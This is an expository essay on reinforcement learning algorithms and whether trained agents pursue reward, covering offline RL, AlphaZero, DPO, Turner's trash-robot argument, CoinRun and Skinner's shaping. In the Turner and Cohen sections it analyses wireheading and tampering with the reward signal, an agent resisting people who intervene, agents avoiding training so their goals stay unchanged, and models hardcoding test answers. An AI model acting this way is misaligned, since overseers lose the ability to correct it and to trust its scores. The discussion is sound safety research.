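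Language-model developers face a mild form of this problem when they generate answers and train on them in parallel, because some answers come from the same model as it was a few updates earlier. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) cites several recent systems for managing these stale samples.

### Q-learning takes a maximum over untried actions

Q-learning trains a critic and usually has no separate actor. In each situation the policy picks the action with the highest predicted value. After an action earns reward r and leads to a new situation s′, the critic's prediction for that action moves toward

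$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The maximum covers every action available in the new situation, including any never tried there.

Suppose that each morning the robot either starts the belt or sorts by hand, which reliably gives a reward of 0.8. Ignoring the discount, Q-learning with the overoptimistic critic values starting the belt at 1, the critic's highest prediction for any speed. The error about one untried speed therefore affects an earlier decision, because the robot starts the belt and runs it at a speed that gives no reward instead of sorting by hand.

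When Q-learning stores its values in a table instead of a network, the result depends on the table's starting values. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) prove in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that Q-learning on fixed data treats an untried action as if it ended the run and gave a reward equal to its entry's starting value. If the entries start at 0, the robot never prefers an untried speed to one that has earned a reward, but if they start at 2, it prefers every untried speed.

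Taking a maximum also turns random errors into a systematic overestimate. If ten untried actions are all worth 0.5 and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest of the ten predictions will average about 0.81.

Haarnoja and colleagues designed soft actor-critic (SAC) partly to limit this effect. SAC gives a stochastic policy an entropy bonus, but it trains that policy by following the critic's slope, as DDPG does. Haarnoja and colleagues considered Williams's estimator but chose the slope because it gives a less noisy gradient estimate. SAC also trains two critics and uses the lower of their predictions. This helps wherever the critics disagree, which is likely for untried actions, but it wouldn't help the sorting robot if both critics extended the same curve.

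### When nobody can correct the critic

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset. Developers use it where experiments are expensive or dangerous. While a robot is still collecting data, overrating an untried action can help, because the robot tries it and learns its real value. Fujimoto and colleagues stress that offline training can't correct this error, because the policy never gets to try the action.

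In one experiment, two DDPG agents learned to control a simulated one-legged hopping robot, training side by side on identical data for a million steps. One agent's actions produced all the data, and the other agent did much worse in every trial. Since the algorithm and the data were the same, the difference must come from whose behavior the data recorded, because only the acting agent kept testing the actions it had come to overrate.

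In another experiment, the agent learned from a million steps of expert behavior. It soon chose actions the expert never took, its predictions diverged, and it failed to learn the task. A more varied dataset, collected with much more random noise, didn't solve the problem either. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) extends the finding to Atari games, where standard algorithms trained on fixed data did worse than the policy that collected it.

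Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the failure to a mismatch between the actions in the dataset, on which the critic trains, and the actions the learned policy would take, on which the critic's targets depend. The policy is trained to favor actions with high predicted values. Kumar and colleagues add a penalty that lowers predictions for actions the policy favors and raises them for actions in the data. They prove that, with a strong enough penalty, the critic doesn't overestimate the policy's value. The resulting policies often achieved returns two to five times as high as those of earlier methods. Fujimoto and colleagues instead restrict the policy to actions similar to those in the data.

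Either remedy would keep the sorting robot away from a speed of 1, but probably also from speeds between 0.5 and 0.7, which are better than anything in its data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, likewise warns that conservative critics tend to underestimate too much. These methods are designed to make something close to the reach claim true, because the alternative is to trust predictions that nobody can check.

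### AlphaZero trains toward the results of a search

A board-game program can examine moves without playing them, because it can compute the resulting positions from the rules. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.), combines this kind of search with a neural network that outputs, for any position, a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) extends the method to chess and shogi as AlphaZero.

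Before each move, AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play from the current position, at every step choosing the move m with the highest value of

$$Q(m) + c\,P(m)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(m)}$$

Q(m) is the average estimate so far of the positions reached through move m, P(m) is the network's probability for m, N(m) is the number of times the search has visited m, and N is the total number of visits to all moves. The constant c sets how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the search tree, the network evaluates it, and the search uses that estimate to update the average for each move that led there.

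In an example position with three moves, values run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network gives the usual move a probability of 90 percent, and the search values it at 0.1. A poor move has a probability of 9 percent and a value of −0.2, and an excellent move has a probability of 1 percent and a value of 0.5. If c is 1.25 and unvisited moves count as 0, the search first visits the excellent move after about 200 simulations. Nearly all the remaining visits go to that move, which ends with about 87 percent of the total.

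The program samples its move according to these visit counts, and training then moves the network's probabilities toward them. The excellent move's probability rises from 1 percent toward 87 percent even if the program plays a different move in that game. REINFORCE would have had to play the excellent move, finish the game and credit the move with a share of the result. In a tournament, AlphaGo Zero's network without search had an Elo rating of 3,055, against 5,185 for the full program. A 200-point lead corresponds to winning about three games in four.

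The search still depends on the network's probabilities. If the usual move were worth 0.5 instead of 0.1, the search would never visit the 1-percent move in 1,600 simulations, however good that move was. AlphaZero adds random noise to the network's probabilities to prevent this. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that the search approximately maximizes estimated value minus a penalty for departing from the network's probabilities.

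Some later variants also assign values to moves that the search never visited. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) warns that this can put a large probability on unvisited moves, which may be catastrophic when one bad move ends the game. Its design plays only visited moves.

The goal claim fits AlphaZero poorly. Its search compares moves by their predicted result, and that result is its reward, so the complete program pursues reward in a straightforward sense. Programmers wrote the search by hand, and whether policy-gradient training can produce a similar search inside a network is a separate question. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, limits his argument for the goal claim to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, such as PPO and REINFORCE.

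### Preference training can favor answers outside the data

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). For each pair it minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the model that training starts from, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the gap between the two log-probabilities widens, even if the preferred response doesn't become more likely. The loss also doesn't determine which responses gain the probability that others lose.

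In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give an example with three responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third zero, and in the only comparison in the data, the first beats the second. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimizes the DPO loss, although most of its probability is on a response absent from the data. This shows only what the loss permits, since gradient steps on a softmax can't raise a probability from exactly zero. But in a small experiment with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the comparisons from 0.11 to 0.23.

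Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found larger effects in language models. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on single prompts to prefer "No" to "Never." The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

A simplified version of their explanation uses two numbers per word. Let "No" be (1, 0), "Never" (1.2, −0.5) and "Yes" (−1, 0), where the first number measures how negative the word is. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" gives a signal along the difference between their vectors, (−0.2, 0.5). If training changes only the model's internal vector for the prompt, each word's logit changes in proportion to the dot product of its vector with that difference. The dot products are −0.2 for "No," −0.49 for "Never" and +0.2 for "Yes." The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended,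 but the logit for "Yes" rises while both of theirs fall. In a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train a Llama model to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. Removing training pairs whose two responses were too similar in the model's internal representation prevented the drop.

The policy gradient has side effects too. In the bandit example, drawing the best arm also made the worst arm more likely. But if a model in GRPO training began to answer "Yes", it would soon write that answer during training and receive a score for it. DPO on a fixed set of comparisons has no such check, so it shares this weakness with offline learning. Collecting pairs from the model being trained reduces the problem, and *3D-Properties* (2024) reports that this generally works better than using pairs from elsewhere.

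### What language-model developers use

*WildTrace* (2026) describes current training recipes as combining supervised fine-tuning on example responses, DPO and reinforcement learning, with GRPO widely used. The core pipeline in Lambert's *Lecture 4*, part of an online course on training language models, also includes rejection sampling. Neither account includes Q-learning, DDPG or AlphaZero-style search among the main stages.

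The three claims therefore best fit the reinforcement learning stage of a typical language model in 2025 and 2026. A behavior that never appeared during that stage may still have come from another one, through demonstrations or the side effects of preference training.

In the table, the update claim holds "narrowly" if the true rewards of untried actions have no effect on training but predictions about them do. "Open" means that knowing the algorithm isn't enough to tell whether the claim holds.

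| Algorithm | Source of reward information | Can it favor untried actions? | Which claims survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, PPO, GRPO | Scores of the policy's own recent samples | Only as a side effect of updates on sampled actions | Update holds; reach and goal open |
| Rejection fine-tuning | Scores used to select the policy's own samples | Only as a side effect | Update holds; reach and goal open |
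| Imitation of borrowed data | Someone else's choice of examples | Yes, if the examples contain them | Update holds if others' samples count; reach fails; goal open |
| Q-learning | Rewards of past actions, extended by a critic | Yes, if the critic rates them highly | Update holds narrowly; reach fails offline and predicts little online; goal doubtful, since the policy picks the highest predicted reward |
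| DDPG, SAC | Rewards of past actions, extended by a critic | Yes, by following the critic's slope | Update holds narrowly; reach fails offline and predicts little online; goal open |
| Conservative offline methods | A fixed dataset, with untried actions marked down | Seldom, by design | Update holds narrowly; reach roughly holds; goal depends on the underlying method |
| AlphaZero | Results of finished games, extended by value estimates and search | Yes, if the search finds them | Update holds narrowly; reach predicts little; goal fails for the complete program |
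| DPO on fixed pairs | Comparisons between two responses | Yes, as a side effect that no later sample corrects | Update holds for the compared responses; reach fails; goal open |

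## Turner's trash robot and the reward button

Knowing that a developer uses PPO or GRPO doesn't settle whether the trained policy will pursue reward itself. The best-known argument for the goal claim, that it won't, is in *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI safety. While writing a doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning theory, Turner still believed that a very capable agent trained with rewards would try to maximize them, if necessary by taking control of whatever delivers them, a step AI researchers call wireheading.

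### The argument in numbered steps

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts a piece of trash in a trash can. The press delivers a reward, and the reward triggers an update. Eventually the robot becomes capable enough to model the button, and it can predict that a press makes whatever it has just done more likely in future. Turner argues that it still won't seize the button, for these reasons:

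1. Each update carries reward information only about behavior in sampled runs (the update claim).
2. The update strengthens the computations that produced the rewarded actions, such as recognizing a piece of trash and reaching for it.
3. In the robot's successful runs, those computations were about trash. The robot never pressed the button, and it chose none of its actions because of a predicted reward.
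4. When the robot later considers a plan, it evaluates the plan with the computations it has at that point. The fact that an action would trigger an update counts for nothing unless some existing computation gives it weight.
5. So nothing in the robot favors pressing the button for the sake of reward.

Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater," because "reward" implies something pleasant that any agent would want. It is much less obvious why a robot would want its cognition updated. The robot may even have a reason not to press the button. The update from pressing it would make the robot press more often and collect less trash, so a robot that chooses plans by how much trash they put in the can would reject that plan. Turner thinks people avoid wireheading for much the same reason.

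The conclusion depends on what counts as pursuing reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. To test the trash robot, one could let it choose between pressing the button while the trash is still on the floor and filling the trash can while the button is disconnected. The definition covers only the agent's choices, so a reward optimizer need not represent reward explicitly in its network.

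Turner's claim is narrower than the essay's title suggests. He expects generally intelligent agents to have some weaker, secondary values around reward. In an exchange with a critic, he gave a roughly 2 to 5 percent chance that agents end up deciding mainly on the basis of reward, or something very close to it, and about a 60 percent chance that they care about it at least somewhat for its own sake.

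All the premises except the update claim are about what networks learn. Most objections are to the premise that successful runs involve no predictions of reward.

### Theorems that assume every action gets tried

Many proofs in reinforcement learning theory show that an algorithm converges to the policy with the highest reward, which is one reason to expect training to produce reward maximizers. If seizing the button earns the most reward, such a proof seems to imply that the robot will seize it.

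Turner's example is value iteration, an algorithm that stores an estimated value for every situation and repeatedly updates each estimate using those of neighboring situations. A large reward far away raises the values of the situations next to it, then of those one step further back, and so on. Suppose collecting trash earns 1 point per step forever, a button 200 steps away gives 1,000 points once, and the discount factor is 0.99. Collecting trash is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points, and walking to the button is worth 1,000 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 134. After enough rounds of updating, the robot must set off for the button. Turner writes that, by the same logic, a person who learned this way would have to cross the world to take an extremely rewarding drug.

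But the algorithm can take the distant reward into account only if it has a complete model of the world or has tried everything. Turner points out that a real agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself, so capable agents won't explore like that and the theorems don't apply to them. He also imagines a StarCraft program that could get a million points from a glitch by performing 300 precise actions in a row. If the program had a 50 percent chance of choosing each action correctly, it would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ attempts on average.

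This is enough to show that the conclusion doesn't follow from the theorems. Similarly, with bandits, a guarantee of eventual success was little help in predicting runs of realistic length. But the point about fatal actions is weaker for software than for robots. A language model can try a disastrous action in an isolated test environment and start afresh on the next run, so developers can let it explore much more widely. Turner accepts that a robot that hit the button by accident early in training would become more likely to hit it again, and he advises keeping the button out of its reach until it can predict what pressing it does. The premise that the robot has never pressed the button therefore depends partly on how developers set up training.

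### What else selection for reward selects for

A better argument that training produces reward maximizers is that it repeatedly strengthens whatever scores well, so it selects for agents that get a lot of reward, and agents that pursue reward should get the most. This argument doesn't require convergence.

Turner first replies that being selected for X doesn't imply trying to achieve X. Evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes they pass on, yet most people don't try to maximize it.

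He replies more specifically that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Suppose an agent gets a reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Then training selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects as it does for getting reward. An agent that pursues any of the three earns the same score, so selecting by score can't favor the reward optimizer.

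### CoinRun

A video game experiment became the standard illustration of this point. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Training used 100,000 computer-generated levels and 200 million time steps. The experiment is dated by current standards, because the agents were small networks trained from scratch on the game's pixels and each run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

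The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but appears to use them to pursue the wrong goal.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, write the definition compactly. Let R be the intended reward, for getting the coin, and R′ a different one, for reaching the right-hand end. 𝓔 is the set of training levels, 𝓔′ the set of test levels, π the trained policy, and π with a superscript a policy that maximizes that reward. Then

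$$\pi|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}}, \qquad \pi|_{\mathcal{E}'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}'}$$

In training, all three policies behave alike. In the test levels, the trained policy behaves as if it were maximizing R′.

When Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels. A crude policy that only moved and jumped to the right did almost as well, at 55.50 percent, because the coin is often in the way. The researchers think the trained agent may have done slightly better because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it.

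Langosco and colleagues also examined PPO's critic. It predicted much more reward at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall and kept going all 114 times it got there. In the same training run, the critic had therefore learned to predict high reward near the wall and the policy had learned to move right, but neither had learned to track the coin.

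The training levels did not favor one of these goals over another. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents ignored it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 percent of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. Armstrong and colleagues instead used an algorithm to infer two candidate goals from unlabeled images of the new levels. A person picked the right one, and after further training on it the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels.

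In a maze game the wrong goal was harder to remove. The reward was a piece of cheese, and agents trained with it always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, and the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A third game rewarded agents for opening chests with keys. Agents trained where keys were scarce kept collecting keys they didn't need when keys were plentiful. Collecting keys had been a common step toward reward during their training, though it never matched reward perfectly.

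These results support Turner's reply to the selection argument, since high reward in training didn't determine which goals the agents learned. They don't test the reward button, because neither the coin nor the wall is the reward signal, and the agents had no way to get reward without reaching the coin. Even an agent that had learned to chase coins perfectly might have chosen the coin over the reward if it could get only one of them.

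### When reward and task come apart

In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised what may be the most serious difficulty. Turner's reply to the selection argument works only if reward and task completion always go together, and in practice they rarely match exactly. Christiano expects that, for an agent that understands the world well, choosing actions that lead to reward will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, so training will tend to favor the reward-seeking policy.

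Suppose the person with the button watches through a camera that can't see behind the trash can. In 2 runs out of 100, the robot can push the item behind the can, which is quicker, and still get a button press. A robot that predicts button presses will score slightly better than one that puts every item in the can. The robot can learn this without exotic exploration, since an item may occasionally fall behind the can by accident. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, gives the more realistic case of a model trained on human ratings, which can almost always do slightly better by reasoning about which answer the human will rate highest.

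CoinRun also gives this objection some support. If randomizing the coin's position in 2 percent of levels was enough to change what the agents pursued, a small share of runs in which reward and task diverge might be enough to shift a robot from collecting trash toward pressing the button. The maze result suggests that an agent can also keep a wrong goal despite many such cases. Neither experiment gave the agent a representation of reward itself, so it is still unknown how often a real divergence would produce a reward optimizer.

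Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like learning, defends Turner by arguing that the order of events matters. If early rewards closely match task completion, the agent may come to care about the task first. By the time it is capable enough to notice that reward and task completion differ, it may avoid situations in which training would change its goals.

In Turner's example, training has rewarded an agent with 1 point for each raspberry, and the agent now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100 points. If it predicts that eating the blueberry would train it to seek blueberries at the expense of raspberries, it can stay out of the maze. It then never samples a run in which it eats the blueberry, so the 100 points never affect its training. Jacob Cannell, another commenter, finds this implausible because an agent that can predict its own updates can also predict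 the larger reward. He bets that EfficientZero, an algorithm that plans with a learned model of its environment, would go for the blueberry.

It probably would, but EfficientZero's planner compares actions by predicted reward because its programmers wrote it to do so. A PPO policy has no such component unless training builds one, so the bet isn't evidence against the premise that an agent evaluates plans with the computations it already has. Turner's scenario does have a weakness, however. The agent must predict its updates accurately and control its exploration before training has taught it to respond to reward, and a less capable robot would walk into the maze.

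### The case for expecting agents to seize the button

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It analyzes an idealized agent that learns its goal from its observations. The agent may learn from a large reward that something in the world is satisfactory, but it may conclude that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

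Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. In his example, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen so far fits both the hypothesis that reward depends on the number on the box and the hypothesis that it depends on the number the camera sends. An agent that considers both plausible can easily test them, for instance by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward goes up, the agent learns that controlling the camera increases its reward. People might take the card away, so an agent that plans far enough ahead also has a reason to stop them.

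The argument assumes that the agent generates and tests hypotheses about its reward, has no strong built-in preference for the intended one, and plans far enough ahead for the experiment to be worthwhile. It also assumes that the agent's actions are powerful enough to secure its reward and that it can outwit people who try to stop it. Cohen agrees that an agent concerned only with its next few rewards shouldn't behave this way.

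For the trash robot, the two hypotheses are that reward comes from trash in the can and that it comes from the button. Turner would answer that the robot isn't looking for the source of its reward. Cohen responds with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to work out what raises the score in each new game, so it must treat the score as evidence about its goal. Cohen argues that an agent that succeeds at this will already be trying to maximize something it observes, and that it can interfere with that observation.

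This is a strong argument against the premise that successful runs involve no predictions of reward, but only for some kinds of training. The video-game agent can't succeed without tracking the score, so every successful run reinforces that tracking. The trash robot has one fixed task and can do it without considering what its reward depends on. Turner allowed for something similar in 2022, when he wrote that a broad range of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward more widely than thoughts specific to any one task. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, goes further, objecting that policy-gradient training can produce networks that contain their own learning algorithms.

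Turner and Cohen disagree partly about wording. Turner would describe a chess program as simply trying to win, while Cohen would say that it believes reward comes from winning. They also disagree about what a capable agent would do by default. Cohen thinks only an enormous built-in preference could stop it from considering that reward comes from the button. Turner sees no reason for that idea to guide the robot's choices.

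Cohen also rejects the comparison with evolution. Evolution is slow and acts only through lives that people actually lead, so it hasn't had time to adapt human desires to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world could test policies in imagined situations and correct the policies before those situations arise. But REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO have no such model. They learn from situations the policy encounters, so in this respect they are more like evolution than like Cohen's improved algorithm.

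Turner attributes to Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the stronger view that reinforcement learning is unsafe because it produces reward maximizers by definition. That claim is wrong because the quantity the algorithm increases isn't necessarily the goal of the resulting policy, and CoinRun is a counterexample. A separate prediction, that very capable agents would learn to seek control of their reward, doesn't depend on the definition but needs premises like Cohen's.

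An agent might also seize the button without being a reward optimizer. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, says that a robot that cares about trash would probably want control of the button so that nobody could change its values. Max H, a forum writer, imagines aliens who train a captive human to predict alien text by operating on the human's brain after each mistake. If the human sees the answer key, they will use it to get perfect scores, but only to make the surgery stop. So even if Turner's argument succeeds, it rules out only one motive for tampering.

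### What weighted updates can build

Max H would narrow Turner's thesis to the claim that running a policy trained with current methods "does not necessarily result in" a system that acts to maximize the reward function. None of the objections so far refute this version, since one agent that runs past the coin is enough to establish it. But it is also a much weaker prediction, because someone who accepts it could still expect most capable agents to be reward optimizers, while Turner's argument, if sound, implies that such agents are unlikely.

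Some critics with experience in machine learning accept the formula but think people draw too much from it. One recalls that researchers were already describing policy gradients as giving more weight to high-reward trajectories in 2016. This critic thinks people with a shallow understanding of the mechanism can wrongly conclude that an algorithm that only reweights trajectories could never produce an intelligent agent that pursues goals. People have made the same mistake about language models, arguing that a system trained to predict the next word can only learn surface statistics.

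Christiano makes a related point about GPT-3, a 2020 language model. If training only strengthened computations a network already had, it is hard to see how a network that tracked word associations could have begun to represent the words' meanings. Turner replies that predicting text gives the network an exact correction toward the right word every time, which reinforcement learning doesn't.

Turner nevertheless changed the essay, which had originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he wrote that this is not true in general, and that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, which shapes the network's computations. His revised description is closer to the mathematics, because the update moves every weight in whatever direction makes the sampled actions more probable. The update may produce a computation that played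 no part in the original action.

The change weakens the argument about the button. Because an update can also create something new, knowing what the robot was computing when it succeeded is no longer enough to predict the result. Turner thinks that updates mostly build on concepts the network already has, so an agent that runs from wolves will easily learn to run from bears. If he is right, the robot's trash-related computations will still most likely lead to more of the same kind, but this conclusion now depends on a claim about how networks learn and no longer follows from the update rule.

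### What Turner has changed since

In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. Turner had originally suggested that the main lessons probably held more generally. The limit excludes systems like AlphaZero and removes much of the conflict with Cohen, whose agent plans with a learned model.

The other major revision concerns language models. In 2022 Turner had considered why an agent early in training wouldn't think that putting trash away leads to reward, act on that thought, and have it reinforced. He answered that a robot starting from scratch in a blue room has no more reason to think that putting trash away leads to reward than to think it leads to a blue wall. By 2025 he had concluded that this reasoning fails for pretrained language models, which already have the concept of reward when reinforcement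 learning begins, so training can reinforce thoughts about it.

Rewards also differ from blue walls in that thinking about the grader can improve a model's score. Suppose 1 percent of a model's responses include reasoning about what the grader will accept, and these succeed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the rest. If each round of rejection fine-tuning exactly reproduced the mix of successful responses, the odds of such reasoning would grow by a fifth per round, and after 26 rounds more than half of all responses would include it. With equal success rates, its share would on average stay at 1 percent. This removes the button argument's premise that successful runs contain no predictions of reward, so for a language model we have to check what they contain.

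Turner now considers direct reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, and gives two further reasons. Pretraining text is full of the idea that smart AIs try to get reward, and a model that classes itself as a smart AI may act that way. He also thinks someone could easily produce a reward optimizer on purpose, perhaps just by telling a language model to prioritize reward. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one spontaneously, and he has proposed criteria for an experiment that could prove him wrong.

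He also rejects the suggestion that current models' cheating on tests has already done so. A model that writes the expected answers to a programming test into its code, instead of solving the problem, has found an unintended way to score well. Turner calls this specification gaming and reserves "reward optimization" for attempts to increase the reward signal for its own sake. To meet his definition, the model would have to choose a higher score even when it could have the completed task instead, and cheating on a test doesn't show which it would choose.

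## How animal trainers reach new behavior through small rewarded steps

Turner's argument about the trash robot starts from what the robot did in its successful runs. Animal trainers can likewise reward only what an animal has actually done, yet they have taught a pigeon to bowl and a dog to run up a wall. Their method shows how far such rewards can move a learner from its original behavior. Other animal experiments show where the comparison with policy-gradient training fails.

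### Operant conditioning

The psychologist B. F. Skinner used the word "operant" for a class of actions with a common effect, such as raising the head above a certain height. Reinforcement means giving the animal something, usually food, when it performs one of those actions. Operant conditioning is the resulting increase in how often the animal performs them, and extinction is the decrease that follows when the food stops.

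Skinner's simplest example appears in *Operant Behavior* (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014), which reprints chapters of a 1953 textbook. A hungry pigeon stands in a box with a food tray that the experimenter can open with a switch. The experimenter looks across the bird's head at a scale on the far wall and picks a line that the head seldom reaches. Every time the head rises above that line, the experimenter briefly opens the tray. The head soon crosses the line more often and starts to cross higher ones, so the experimenter can raise the standard almost at once. Within a minute or two, the head seldom drops below the first line.

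Skinner rejected the idea that the pigeon "learns that it will get food" by stretching its neck. He thought an animal's history of rewards explains its behavior, and "there is no current goal" to take into account. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* makes the same point about his theory, in which the link between actions and rewards selects behavior without the need for an intelligent animal to select it. Skinner goes further than Turner, who thinks trained agents do have goals but doubts that reward is usually one of them.

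### Teaching a pigeon to peck a spot

Pigeons seldom peck at a particular spot on a wall. An experimenter who simply waited for a peck might wait hours, days or weeks. Skinner instead proceeded in stages:

1. Give the bird food when it turns slightly toward the spot, from anywhere in the cage. It soon turns that way more often.
2. Stop rewarding turns, and wait until the bird makes a slight movement toward the spot.
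3. Reward only positions closer and closer to the spot.
4. Reward only a slight forward movement of the head.
5. Reward only contact between beak and spot.

This usually takes two or three minutes. Skinner wrote that the original probability of the final action is very low and in some cases "may even be zero." The trainer has to raise the standard at the right speed. In *How to Teach Animals*, a 1951 magazine article, Skinner warns readers training a dog that if they withhold the reward too long, the dog may stop doing what it has just learned, and they will have to go back a step. Even a one-second delay in the reward destroys much of its effect, so trainers mark the right movement at once with a click that the animal already associates with food. The sorting robot gets only one count for ten choices, with no signal to mark which choices were right.

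Skinner discovered how well this works in 1943, on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis. Peterson writes in *The World's First Look at Shaping* that automatic equipment had delivered the food in Skinner's experiments until then. While waiting for a government decision on a wartime project, Skinner and two students, Keller Breland and Norman Guttman, tried to teach a pigeon to bowl. According to Pryor in *When B.F. Skinner Discovered Shaping*, Skinner worked the feeder switch by hand, rewarding the bird first for looking at the ball, then for touching it, then for pecking it harder. Very quickly the pigeon was knocking the ball all over the compartment. Skinner named the method shaping.

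Shaping still depends on what the animal already does. Skinner noted that the peck usually appears ready-made, so the trainer teaches the bird where to peck, not how. In 1952 a magazine writer challenged Skinner to make a dog run up a wall, and he did it in 20 minutes by rewarding jumps to higher and higher stripes. Peterson thinks Skinner was lucky that the dog was a Dalmatian, a breed that jumps a lot. Skinner had put up the stripes to judge the height of the jumps, but Peterson suspects from the photographs that the dog was jumping at the stripes. Jumping higher and jumping at the stripes earned the same reward, as did reaching the coin and reaching the end wall in CoinRun.

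### The same process with a bell curve

Suppose a policy's only action is to produce a number a, drawn from a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation 1. Training changes only m, which starts at 0. The gradient of a draw's log-probability with respect to m is a − m, so the average update to m is proportional to the average of r(a) × (a − m), where r(a) is the reward.

The trainer wants numbers of 5 or above, which at the start have a probability of about 3 in 10 million. If only those numbers pay, with a reward of 1, the average push is

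$$\int_5^\infty a\,\frac{e^{-a^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,da \;=\; \frac{e^{-12.5}}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \;\approx\; 0.0000015$$

A policy that learns from one draw at a time, with no baseline, doesn't change until its first success, which takes about 3.5 million draws on average.

If the reward instead equals the number itself, the average push is 1 wherever the mean is, so 50 steps of size 0.1 bring the mean to 5. Half of all draws are then 5 or above. The policy will usually have produced such numbers well before that, because their probability is 1 in 740 when the mean is 2 and 1 in 6 when it is 4. With one random draw per step and the mean as the baseline, about 95 percent of runs end with a mean between 3.2 and 7.1.

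Skinner's rising line falls between these two cases. Suppose any number above 1 earns a reward of 1, and the policy at first produces such numbers on 16 percent of draws. With a step size of 0.1, the average push brings the mean to 1 in about 30 steps. By then the share of draws above 2 has risen from 2 to 16 percent, much as the pigeon's head began to cross higher lines. If the trainer then moves the line to 2, and keeps raising it by 1 until it reaches 5, the mean reaches 5 in about 150 steps in total. A trainer who starts with the line at 3 needs nearly 900 steps to bring the mean to 3, compared with about 90 for one who starts at 1 and raises the line by 1 each time. Starting with the line at 5, it takes about 1.4 million steps to bring the mean to 5.

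The reach claim must therefore concern what the policy samples at any point in training. This example would refute a claim about the starting policy alone, because a behavior with a starting probability of 3 in 10 million became routine within 50 updates. As with the robot that came to throw bottles, we can't predict from the starting policy where training will lead, but the numbers rise gradually and the training record contains every intermediate value.

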